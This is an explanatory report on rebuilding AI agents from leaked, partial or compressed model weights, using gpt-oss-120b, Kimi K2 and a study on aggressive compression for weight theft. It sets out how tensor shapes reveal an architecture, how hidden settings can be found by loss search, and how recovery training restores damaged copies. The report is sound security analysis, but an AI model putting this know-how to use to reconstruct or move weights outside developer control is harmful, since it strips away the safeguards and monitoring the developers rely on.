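# Rebuilding an autonomous AI system from leaked or incomplete model weights

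## The parts of an autonomous AI system and the ways its weights become public

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that works on a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or editing code. A trained model chooses each action. The model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text and practice tasks. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and their models are called "open-weight". Weights have also leaked, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in March 2023.

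Weights do nothing without other software to load them, feed them text and act on the output. A person who has only the weights, or only some of them, must find or rebuild the rest. How much of the original system they could restore depends on which parts are missing and on what counts as a successful rebuild.

### One bug fix, from request to result

A programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Codex normally calls one of OpenAI's closed models over the internet. But the model's address is a setting, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, so Codex can use any server that follows the same interface. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models compatible with that interface. In this example, the programmer uses the larger one, gpt-oss-120b.

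The first part to run is the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent (some authors call it a scaffold). *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by its control over what the model sees, which tools the model may call, where state is stored and when execution may stop. Codex begins by assembling a prompt from standing instructions written for a particular model, a list of tools with descriptions, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands may run), the current directory and, last, the programmer's request.

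On the server, software arranges these items in the layout used in training, with special markers to show where each message begins and who wrote it. gpt-oss uses the "harmony" format, which OpenAI calls critical to getting the models' best performance. The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries.

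Inference software loads the weights into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and performs the sequence of operations that use them, called the model's architecture. A short configuration file specifies how to assemble that sequence. Each pass through it produces one new token, which the software appends to the text before starting the next pass. A few sampling settings control how the software chooses among likely tokens, and they are easy to get wrong. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of the anomalies it investigated in its open-weight Kimi models to misuse of these settings.

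The finished output is either an answer or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as running a shell command. Here the first call would probably run the test suite. Codex executes the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which covers a rival coding agent, gives a likely sequence for this request: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The loop stops when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call.

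The prompt grows with every pass, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter summary once it passes a certain length. For longer-term memory, Claude Code keeps notes in files between sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, when a new session starts.

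External safeguards are separate from the refusals that training builds into the weights. The harness may require the user's approval before it runs a command, or confine the command to the sandbox. In one mode of Claude Code, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. A company that hosts its own model can also monitor the traffic.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such products and adopts the equation "agent = model + harness". The equation is a good shorthand but too coarse for someone rebuilding a system, because the prompt layout, tokenizer and inference software lie between the model and the harness and can fail independently. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* separates a harness layer, an interface layer that prepares the context and turns it into tokens, and an inference layer.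 This division is closer to what a rebuilder has to supply.

### Inside the model

gpt-oss-120b is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and OpenAI has published its dimensions (some of them leaked shortly before the release). The first step looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 2,880 numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension. The list then passes through 36 layers. Each layer contains two blocks, and each block computes a correction and adds it to the list:

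h ← h + f(h)

Here h is the list of 2,880 numbers and f is the block's calculation. The list is the same length at every layer.

The first block in each layer is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It has 64 heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights for determining which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. The second block contains 128 small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the four with the highest scores run. Because of this design, called a mixture of experts, the model uses only about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights for any one token. The expert blocks hold about 98 per cent of all the weights, and each expert has about 25 million.

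After the last layer, one more matrix converts the list into scores:

z = W h

W has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, so z contains one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

### Parts that only training needs

Building the model required three further parts that the agent does not use when it fixes a bug. The first is the data, which for gpt-oss was trillions of tokens of text that OpenAI filtered for hazardous content. The second is the set of practice environments, simulated workplaces in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. The third is the recipe, which consists of the order of the training stages, the scoring rules and the many settings that keep training stable. Training also requires computing time, which for gpt-oss-120b was 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100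 processors.

According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers of frontier models now also use specific harnesses in the later stages of training, which makes the harness part of how the agent behaves. For example, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company, which makes a code editor, trained its model in the same harness that its customers use, with equivalent tools, in environments built to resemble real sessions. Weights trained this way are fitted to software that the weight files do not contain.

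### Forms of partial disclosure

In this report, a disclosure is partial when it contains only some of a system's weights, or all of them without the surrounding infrastructure. Most open-weight releases are partial too, though they vary widely. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights with the tokenizer, a guide to the prompt format and basic reference harnesses for the tools. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that a developer cannot withdraw access once people have downloaded the files.

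| Form | What the holder has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights without code | Every weight at full precision | Inference software, harness, tools, memory, external safeguards, data, environments and recipe; often also the configuration and tokenizer |
| Some layers or experts | A subset of the weights | The other weights, and possibly everything in the first row |
| A compressed copy | The whole model with fewer bits per weight, or with some weights cut out | The lost precision or the deleted weights, and possibly everything in the first row |
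| An adapter | A small set of changes to a larger base model | The base model itself, and the software to combine the two |
| One layer inferred from outside | An estimate of one matrix | All the other layers and all the surrounding parts |
| A release incomplete by design | Most of the weights, perhaps with code and documentation | The part that the developer holds back |

Even the case in the first row lacks more than code. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a joint warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that open weights often come as just files, without the guardrails and security monitoring that a provider would run.

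The loss in the second row can be negligible or severe. In gpt-oss-120b, one expert holds about 0.02 per cent of the weights and one layer about 3 per cent. The list of numbers stays the same length from layer to layer, so software can skip a missing layer and run the rest, though without that layer's corrections.

Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b would fill about 218 gibibytes. The published files take up 60.8 gibibytes because OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each. OpenAI did the later stages of training in that format, so the published files are the original and no better version exists. A copy that a third party compressed after training is less precise than the original. The Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 under the name Miqu was such a copy. Pruning, the other main method of compression,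 deletes weights.

An adapter is small, and useless without its base model, because it stores only a compact description of a change to that model's weights. In each layer of gpt-oss-120b, the matrix that feeds the attention heads has 2,880 × 4,096 entries, about 11.8 million. A common kind of adapter stores two thin matrices whose product is the change to the large one. With an inner width of 16, the two together hold about 112,000 numbers, roughly 1 per cent as many as the large matrix.

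An outsider can sometimes infer a layer without any file, by sending a model many queries and analysing the scores it returns. The last matrix, W, is the natural target because it produces the logits directly. In gpt-oss-120b, it holds about half a per cent of the weights. Finally, a developer may deliberately publish a model with a piece missing, and keep that piece on its own servers or in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read.

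### Four levels of reconstruction

At level 1 the model runs, meaning that the software loads the weights, applies the operations in the right order and produces coherent text. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt that got about this far. An engineer hosted Moonshot's Kimi K2 with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, and the model answered nearly all of about 4,000 test requests. But it produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Most of the failures occurred because vLLM dropped one option without warning, which left the prompt without the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

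A rebuild reaches level 2 when it matches the original on short tests. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting and without tools, scores 92.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Ten days after the model's release, Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discussed measurements of it at eleven hosting companies. Six had a median score of 93.3 per cent, which is level 2 on this test. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0 per cent because an old version of vLLM ignored the reasoning setting, and its score rose to 93.3 per cent after Microsoft fixed this. CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7 per cent, and Willison thinks the compression helps explain the gap. These hosts had full documentation, so their speed is a best case for anyone starting from leaked files.

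At Level 3, the rebuilt system matches the original as an agent on long tasks. Someone would reach this level by running the weights in their own harness and fixing the same share of a large set of real bugs as the developer's agent does. Kimi K2 on vLLM came nearer to this after repairs, making about 1,000 valid tool calls (the post gives 1,007 in a table and 971 in the text), but it still made over 300 invalid ones. Moonshot's service had no invalid calls, partly because it runs a component that prevents the model from calling any tool the request does not offer. Valid tool calls are necessary for long tasks but not sufficient. Even the popular bug-fixing tests are a weak measure of long work, because most of their fixes are short. Cursor puts the median fix in two versions of SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, at 7 to 10 changed lines, compared with 181 in tasks from its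 own engineers' sessions.

At level 4 the holder can develop the model further. Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights. It continued training the model on a large dataset, mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark. Its predecessor, Composer 1.5, scored 44.2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), but both are Cursor products, so the comparison does not show how much the extra training improved Kimi. The same article cites a Cursor employee who said that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the Kimi base. Cursor later repeated the procedure from the same weights to make Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its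 Agent*.

A holder can skip a level. Cursor trained Moonshot's model into a different agent without needing to reproduce Moonshot's own, so a holder with enough data and computing power could reach level 4 without passing through level 3. The size of a disclosure also doesn't determine the level its holder can reach. An adapter alone falls short of level 1, but an adapter for a base model that anyone can download might let its holder reach the same level as the full weights would. A heavily compressed copy can run well and still fail at level 2.

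This is often why people disagree about leaked weights. Sella Nevo, who directs a centre at the research organisation RAND, says in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that weights do not always reveal the exact architecture. But he argues that this and the other missing pieces are "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights. His claim about cost is hard to dispute. The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined has about 100 lines of code, and its makers report results on bug-fixing tests in the same range as those of far larger systems, though the models used were different. But the cost of a part is a poor guide to how much damage its absence does at level 3, as the one dropped option in Kimi K2's prompt shows. The engineer who found that fault had help from Moonshot, which also corrected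 the published files, and someone working from stolen weights could not count on either.

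## What weight files reveal about a model's architecture

Someone who has only a model's weight files must work out its architecture before they can run it, and the files help a good deal. They consist of tensors, which are grids of numbers with one or more dimensions. Each tensor has a name, a shape (its length along each dimension) and a number format. Safetensors, a common file format for weights, stores this information in a plain-text header at the front of the file, so anyone can read it without running the model.

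The download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* lists seven safetensors files, totaling about 65.2 gigabytes, and a 377-byte configuration file. Suppose someone has the safetensors files but has lost the configuration file.

### Deriving the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b

This person could learn much about the architecture from the tensor names alone. In the version for Hugging Face's software, the names follow patterns such as `model.layers.0.mlp.router`, which contains the layer number and the tensor's job. But a developer can strip or scramble the names, so it also matters how much this person could infer from the tensors' shapes without them.

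Two tensors have the shape 201,088 × 2,880. They are the token table at the start of the model and the output matrix at the end, so their two lengths are the vocabulary size and the hidden dimension. The hidden dimension is 2,880, because that length also appears in nearly every other large tensor, while 201,088 appears in none of them. (An outsider can sometimes infer the hidden dimension through a model's interface, without any file.) The remaining shapes form a set that repeats 36 times, once per layer.

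The largest tensors in each set belong to the experts. *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, a code file for a compressed copy of the smaller gpt-oss model, shows their layout. With the larger model's numbers filled in, one tensor is 128 × 2,880 × 5,760 and the other is 128 × 2,880 × 2,880. The first dimension is the number of experts, which the router's 128 × 2,880 matrix confirms because it must have one row per expert. The length 5,760 is twice 2,880, so the first tensor probably holds two matrices side by side. Each expert would then have three 2,880 × 2,880 matrices, and three is the usual number in current models.

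The number and width of the attention heads are harder to determine. In gpt-oss, the matrix that produces the queries (the lists that the heads use to search earlier tokens) is 2,880 × 4,096, and 4,096 could mean 64 heads of width 64 or 32 heads of width 128, both common widths. Raschka explains in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that each head also has one learned number, an "attention sink", which lets the head pay little attention to any token. The tensor that holds these numbers has 64 entries, so there are 64 heads of width 64. The matrices for keys and values, the lists that queries search through, are only 512 wide, which gives 512 / 64 = 8 key-value heads, each shared by eight query heads. Sinks are unusual, and in a model without them, the holder would have to try both widths.

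The weights can also indicate which type of normalization a model uses. Normalization rescales a list of numbers before a calculation to keep them in a workable range. The older method, LayerNorm, usually learns a scale vector and a shift vector, while RMSNorm has no shift, as Raschka notes. Finding one learned vector per normalization step instead of two therefore suggests RMSNorm.

The holder can check these readings by counting. OpenAI published the number of weights in each part of the model:

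| Part | Calculation | Result (billions) | Published (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert matrices | 36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 | 114.66 | 114.71, including the next row |
| Expert biases and routers | 36 × 128 × (8,640 + 2,881) | 0.05 | |
| Attention matrices | 36 × 2 × 2,880 × (4,096 + 512) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Vocabulary matrices | 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Total | | 116.83 | 116.83 |

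(Biases are learned constants that a layer adds to the result of a multiplication.) The derived total matches OpenAI's published total to the last digit.

A similar check confirms the number formats. The expert weights take 4.25 bits each because the format stores every weight in 4 bits and adds one 8-bit scale for each group of 32 weights (4 + 8/32 = 4.25). At that rate, the experts take up about 60.9 gigabytes. The other 2.17 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 4.3 gigabytes, which brings the total to 65.2 gigabytes, the size of the seven files. A holder who assumed 16 bits for every weight would conclude that the model had about 33 billion weights.

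The published configuration agrees with all of this. Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the documentation for its version of the model, lists a hidden size of 2,880, 36 layers, 128 experts, 64 attention heads of width 64, 8 key-value heads and a vocabulary of 201,088. But a matching total shows only that the holder has found every tensor and read its shape correctly. The total would be the same if software connected the tensors in the wrong order or with the wrong operations between them.

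### Settings that leave no trace in the shapes

Training saves the numbers that it adjusts. A choice that the developers wrote into the code and never let training change has no tensor, however much the model depends on it. For gpt-oss-120b the important ones are these:

| Setting | Correct value | A plausible wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per token | 4 | 8, as in Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Activation function | SwiGLU with clipping and altered constants | Ordinary SwiGLU |
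| Position encoding | RoPE with base 150,000 and scaling factor 32 | RoPE with another base or no scaling |
| Attention window | 128 tokens in every second layer | Full attention in every layer |
| Place of normalization | Before each block | After each block |
| Prompt format | harmony | The format of another model family |

A developer's minor public remarks can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has said that gpt-oss-120b uses 5.13 billion weights per token. Attention, the routers and the output matrix account for about 1.55 billion of them, and each active expert adds about 0.9 billion across the 36 layers, so the model must use four experts per token in each layer. If a closed model's developer publishes no such figure, the holder of the weights would have to find the number of active experts by experiment.

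Position encoding shows how a change of fashion can remove evidence. Attention has no sense of word order unless the model adds it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a learned vector for every position in the text, so its files contain a tensor as long as its context window. Most current models use RoPE, which instead rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position:

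angle = p × b^(−2i/d)

Here p is the position, i is the number of the pair, d is the width of the head and b is a constant called the base. Software computes the angles when it needs them, so the weight files store nothing for RoPE. Lecture notes on the gpt-oss code from Oakland University give a base of 150,000, an initial context of 4,096 tokens and a scaling factor of 32. Multiplying the initial context by the scaling factor gives 131,072 tokens, the model's full context window. The scaling method, YaRN, also changes the angles, so someone who knew the base and the context length would still need to identify the method.

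Tensor shapes don't reveal the attention window either. In half of the layers of gpt-oss-120b, each token can attend to only the last 128 tokens, and in the other half it can attend to all the preceding text, but both kinds of layer have tensors of the same shape. There is also no standard pattern to assume. According to Raschka, Google's Gemma 2 alternates full layers with windows of 4,096 tokens, whereas Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each full one and a window of 1,024. The position encoding can also differ between windowed and full layers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-weight model in which only the windowed layers use RoPE, so a holder who applied RoPE throughout would get every full-attention layer wrong.

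Public documentation doesn't always settle the details either. After the router picks four experts, the software weights their outputs. OpenAI's model card says it uses softmax, which makes the four weights add up to 1. NVIDIA's *gpt oss 120b* (2025) describes a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately, so the weights can add up to anything between 0 and 4. The router's tensor is the same in either case. OpenAI's account is the better guide because it made the model, but someone who relied on NVIDIA's page would implement a different calculation.

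The prompt format isn't part of the model's calculation. On OpenAI's download page for the model, the prompt template is a separate file of 16.7 kilobytes, eight times as long as the main configuration file. Some of OpenAI's rules would be hard to guess. For example, software should remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation before sending the next request, and it sets the amount of reasoning with a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message.

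A more basic problem is that the row count of 201,088 doesn't show which piece of text belongs to which row. Without the tokenizer's list of these matches, the model's output is a string of meaningless numbers. In this case an outsider could have made a good guess, because the tokenizer extends one that OpenAI already used for GPT-4o and had made public. If a developer kept its tokenizer private, whoever held the weights would have to work out which text each number stands for.

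### An activation function with five extra constants

The activation function deserves a closer look, because here OpenAI departed from common practice. An activation function is a simple operation that the model applies to each number between two matrix multiplications. Without one, the matrices would collapse into a single matrix and the expert could compute very little. In an ordinary SwiGLU, the expert multiplies its input by two matrices, called gate and up, and combines the results before it applies the third matrix, called down. If g is a number from the gate matrix and u the matching number from the up matrix, the combination is

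u × g × σ(g)

where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. LLM Compressor's *gpt oss*, the documentation of a compression tool, gives the version in gpt-oss:

(u + 1) × g × σ(1.702 g)

The software also clips g and u at 7 first. In *What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, Costello and Hsu (2025) count five new constants in the code and call the change striking because SwiGLU had become the default almost everywhere.

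The configuration doesn't fully specify the activation function either. Hugging Face's documentation lists it as "silu", which normally means the plain function g × σ(g). SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b* notes that the configuration file includes the clipping limit of 7. But the 1.702 and the added 1 are in the code, so someone with both the weights and the documented settings could still build the expert incorrectly.

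The size of the error depends on which part of the formula the rebuilder leaves out. For g = 2 and u = 0.1, the correct formula gives 2.13. Leaving out the 1.702 gives 1.94, which is 9 per cent too low. Leaving out the added 1 gives about 0.19, less than a tenth of the correct value. Costello and Hsu suggest that the added 1 may be there to make "multiply by one" the default when the up values are close to zero. If they are right, a rebuild without it would lose most of what the experts contribute.

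### The leak of August 2025

Some of these details became public before OpenAI released the model on August 5, 2025. Four days earlier, *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) reported that OpenAI was about to release models of up to 120 billion parameters with 128 experts. According to the machine-written summary of the article, the evidence came from deleted repositories and configuration files. A Hacker News thread, which the site frontpage reproduces, linked to a post by the Twitter user main_horse under the headline "OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face".

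The best confirmation is an example in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), in which a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it "have leaked onto the internet in the last couple days" and asks how many experts it has per layer. The model uses its browsing tool 28 times and finds an article that lists 36 layers, 128 experts and 4 active experts.

Anyone with the tensors could have counted the layers and the experts. But no tensor shape contains the number of active experts, which was four, so that number must have come from a configuration file, from code or from somebody who knew it. This fits Daws's account, and it means the leak isn't evidence that outsiders can work out a full architecture from the weights.

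A mistake in the Hacker News thread also suggests that at least some of the people discussing the leak were working from fragments of the configuration. One commenter wrote that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was dense, with no separate experts. Another later corrected this, saying that it has 21 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion of them per token. A list of the model's tensors would have prevented the error, since its expert tensors have a first dimension of length 32. OpenAI then released the weights with working code, which made a rebuild from leaked files unnecessary.

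### Testing a guess against ordinary text

A holder who has filled the gaps with guesses needs some way to tell good guesses from bad ones. Fortunately for the holder, a language model comes with a built-in test. Its training rewarded it for predicting the next token, so a correct reconstruction should predict ordinary text well. The standard measure is the loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xₜ) is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, given everything before it. Lower loss is better. A broken reconstruction that treats all 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely has a loss of ln 201,088, or about 12.2. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1. Hugging Face's version of gpt-oss returns the loss when a user supplies the correct tokens along with the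 text.

The test requires the tokenizer and some text, but no access to the original model. This matters for a stolen model that the developer never released, because the thief has nothing to compare it with. For gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI published a set of evaluations so that people could verify their own implementations, as Willison (2025) describes in *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac*.

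For known variants, searching for the settings that give the lowest loss takes little compute. Suppose six settings are unknown and each has five plausible values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testing one combination on 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations with gpt-oss-120b, since each active weight needs roughly two operations per token. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish one test in about a second and all of them in a little over four hours. Often the holder wouldn't need to test every combination. If correcting one setting lowers the loss while others are still wrong, the holder can fix the settings one at a time, which takes about 30 tests.

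Constants such as the RoPE base or the 1.702 can take any value, so a rebuilder can't try every option. But small changes to such a constant usually cause small changes in the loss, so a rebuilder can adjust it step by step to reduce the loss. Costello and Hsu used a similar method for a different purpose. They replaced the hard clipping in the gpt-oss activation function with a smooth curve, then learned the function's five constants by training a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. The learned values differed between layers. The counterpart of the 1.702 fell from about 1.4 in the early layers to 0.4 near the end. With the weights held fixed, the same method should recover constants that a developer left out of the files, though Costello and Hsu did not try this.

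The test text has to suit the setting being checked. A 128-token window and full attention give identical results on a passage of fewer than 128 tokens, so the loss can't distinguish them. Mistakes in position scaling may also do most of their damage in long texts. The loss on ordinary prose is almost no evidence of whether the prompt format is correct. The Kimi K2 installation that lost most of its tool calls because of one missing marker would probably have shown no fault on this test. A good loss establishes that the model runs (level 1) and makes level 2 likely, but level 3 requires a test with tools and long tasks.

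### Operations missing from the list

The search works only if the right operation is among the candidates. Any rebuilder would include an ordinary SwiGLU, GELU and a few relatives. They might also include the constant 1.702, which is commonly used to approximate GELU with a sigmoid. The added 1 is less obvious. A rebuilder who had never seen it would find that every candidate gave a poor loss, and would have to invent new ones without being able to tell from the loss which operation was wrong.

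The unfamiliar part of gpt-oss is one line of arithmetic, and the tensors around it have familiar shapes. An experienced engineer might guess it after some days of looking at the values that pass through the experts. A new type of layer would be much harder to work out, because a shape only gives the size of the input and output. Several unknown operations at once would be harder still. If every candidate for one operation gives a loss near 12 as long as another is wrong, the holder cannot use the loss to fix them one by one.

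A closed frontier model may have an architecture similar to those of open models. Raschka finds little new in gpt-oss and says that leading developers tend to use the same base architecture with small changes. He suggests, in what he calls pure speculation, that this is because staff move between companies, nobody has found anything better than the transformer, and most gains come from data and training methods. Costello and Hsu also say that the major labs mostly copy one another's designs.

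These judgements rest on models whose architecture is public, and a company may well choose a more conventional design for a model it intends to publish. The headline of Goldman (2025), *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, said that OpenAI was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. gpt-oss is probably an easier case than the best closed models, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Published designs have also grown more varied. Raschka's *nemotron 3 ultra latent moe* reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers, of which only 12 use attention. Another 48 use Mamba-2, which carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens, and the last 48 hold a variant of the mixture of experts. A model like this would have been very hard to decode in 2023, but these operations are now in public code. Each open release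 adds more, which helps whoever holds the weights of a closed model.

### From person-months to millions of person-years

The most direct public discussion of this question is *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The person who started it asked whether thieves who stole an unreleased frontier model, with no public information about it, would end up with an "inferior bizarro model".

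One respondent thought that the list of tensors would reveal a lot and that trying the standard activation functions in turn wouldn't take long. The respondent doubted that brute force could recover a whole frontier architecture, because such a model has too many tensors. But the number of different operations makes the search harder than the number of tensors does, since the layers of gpt-oss repeat and someone who decodes a few tensors has decoded nearly all of them. The same respondent reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was confident a wrong activation function would leave the model obviously broken. The respondent suspected instead that language models are "weirdly resilient" and might work anyway. The arithmetic for gpt-oss suggests that both can be right, because leaving out the 1.702 might be hard to notice but leaving out the 1 would probably be disastrous.

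Another respondent guessed that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contained, and that most of the time would go into reinventing algorithms. Such a wide range mainly reflects uncertainty, but there is some evidence for the lower end. The respondent recalled that people needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's Gemma working properly, despite having a paper describing it and an implementation, though a faulty one. The Kimi K2 repairs, which needed the developer's help, also support the lower end.

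The upper end, millions of person-years, is hard to believe. No AI company has spent anything like a million person-years designing its models, and a rebuilder with finished weights can test an idea in seconds, while an inventor must train a model to find out whether a new operation is any good. That advantage shrinks if the loss doesn't improve until several ideas are right at once, so for a very unusual architecture the work could still be large. Years of work by a skilled team seems a more sensible pessimistic estimate, though nobody has run the experiment.

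Two replies in the thread object to the premise, arguing that anyone who can steal the weights can very likely steal at least part of the code, which would leave little of the architecture to work out. This is persuasive for a theft from the servers that run a model, because those servers also need working inference software. File sizes support the objection too. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up more than 65 gigabytes and its original configuration file takes up 377 bytes, so controls that limit how much data can leave a building make the weights harder to copy but do almost nothing to protect the settings.

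The argument is weaker for other routes. An employee may have access to a company's stored weights but not its source code. Someone may upload the wrong folder or pass on only some of the files. In such cases the weights could leak without the code, and the difficulty of replacing the code would depend on how far the developer had moved from published designs.

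## Restoring a model from an incomplete or compressed copy

A leak can damage the weights as well as separate them from their code. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fill seven files, so someone who received only six would lack about five layers' worth of numbers. Someone else might have every weight, but stored in so few bits that the model no longer produces sensible text. A third person might have several fine-tuned versions of a model and want the base model they were all trained from. The architecture may be clear in all of these cases, so the main question is how much of the lost ability the holder can recover.

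The usual remedy is recovery training, also called healing. The holder starts from the damaged weights and trains them for a short time, often on ordinary text. A standard estimate of the cost of training is

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights used for each token, and D is the number of tokens. If N stays the same, recovery uses the same fraction of the original computation as of the original tokens.

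### Lost precision

Mild compression needs little or no repair. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods keep a model close to the original at up to fourfold compression, or about 4 bits per weight. The researchers then tried much higher compression.

Brown and colleagues' method cuts the weight matrices into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a list of typical groups. It then approximates the remaining error in the same way, between one and four times. The file stores positions in the lists instead of weights. To restore the model, software looks up each position to produce a full-size set of approximate weights, which recovery training then adjusts. Most compression research aims for a model that stays small while it runs, but this method restores the model to full size so that training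 can change every weight freely.

They tested the method on two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, measuring their MMLU scores and their loss on C4, a collection of web text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Recovery tokens | MMLU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | none | none | 56.5 | 3.28 |
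| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9× | 1 billion | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9× | 1 billion | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6× | 1 billion | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Random weights, same size | – | – | 1 billion | 25.6 | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | none | none | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3× | 50 million | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1× | 50 million | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5× | 50 million | 48.5 | 3.22 |

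The model lost surprisingly little accuracy at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call the loss a 1.6 per cent reduction, but it is 1.6 points out of 56.5, or about 5 per cent of the model's margin over guessing. The row for random weights is the important control. That model received the same training and stayed at chance, so the recovery text alone could not have taught the compressed model what it needed for MMLU, and most of that knowledge must have survived the compression.

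The training took very little compute. It used a billion tokens, or 0.014 per cent of the roughly 7 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen2. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, which an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would finish in about six hours. The same share of gpt-oss-120b's 2.1 million H100 hours would be 300 hours. But that figure is extrapolated from a model nearly eighty times smaller, and training on general text may not restore what a developer added through reinforcement learning.

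Some of the paper's larger claims are weaker. Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit copy as 16 times smaller than the original, but 16 / 1.15 is 13.9. More seriously, the larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse than the smaller one even though it was compressed less. At 1.52 bits, its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, a loss of about half its margin over guessing. It had only a twentieth as much recovery training, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model was more easily damaged by compression or needed more of that training.

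The boldest claim concerns Meta's Llama-3-70B, which Brown and colleagues think their method might compress to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold. The whole model would then fit in less than 900 megabytes. They did not run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models, so the claim rests on weight error, the average squared difference between the original weights and the compressed ones. Information theory gives a reason to be careful with this measure. If the weights were independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², no compressed copy with R bits per weight could have an average squared error below

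E = σ² × 2^(−2R)

At 1.15 bits per weight, the minimum squared error is 20 per cent of the weights' variance. At 0.1 bits it is 87 per cent, hardly better than replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some patterns that a compression method can exploit, but the patterns would have to be very strong to make a copy at 0.1 bits usable. Squared error is also smaller when the weights are small, so a low error for Llama-3-70B may be weak evidence of what the model could still do.

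Brown and colleagues measured performance at such extremes in some cases, but their results are unclear. For the small Pythia models, they say in the text that the loss starts to deteriorate quickly at around 0.1 bits, but in the caption to the same graph they put this point at 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model. The strongest compression in their main results, 0.58 bits or about 28-fold, lowered Qwen2-1.5B's MMLU score by eight points.

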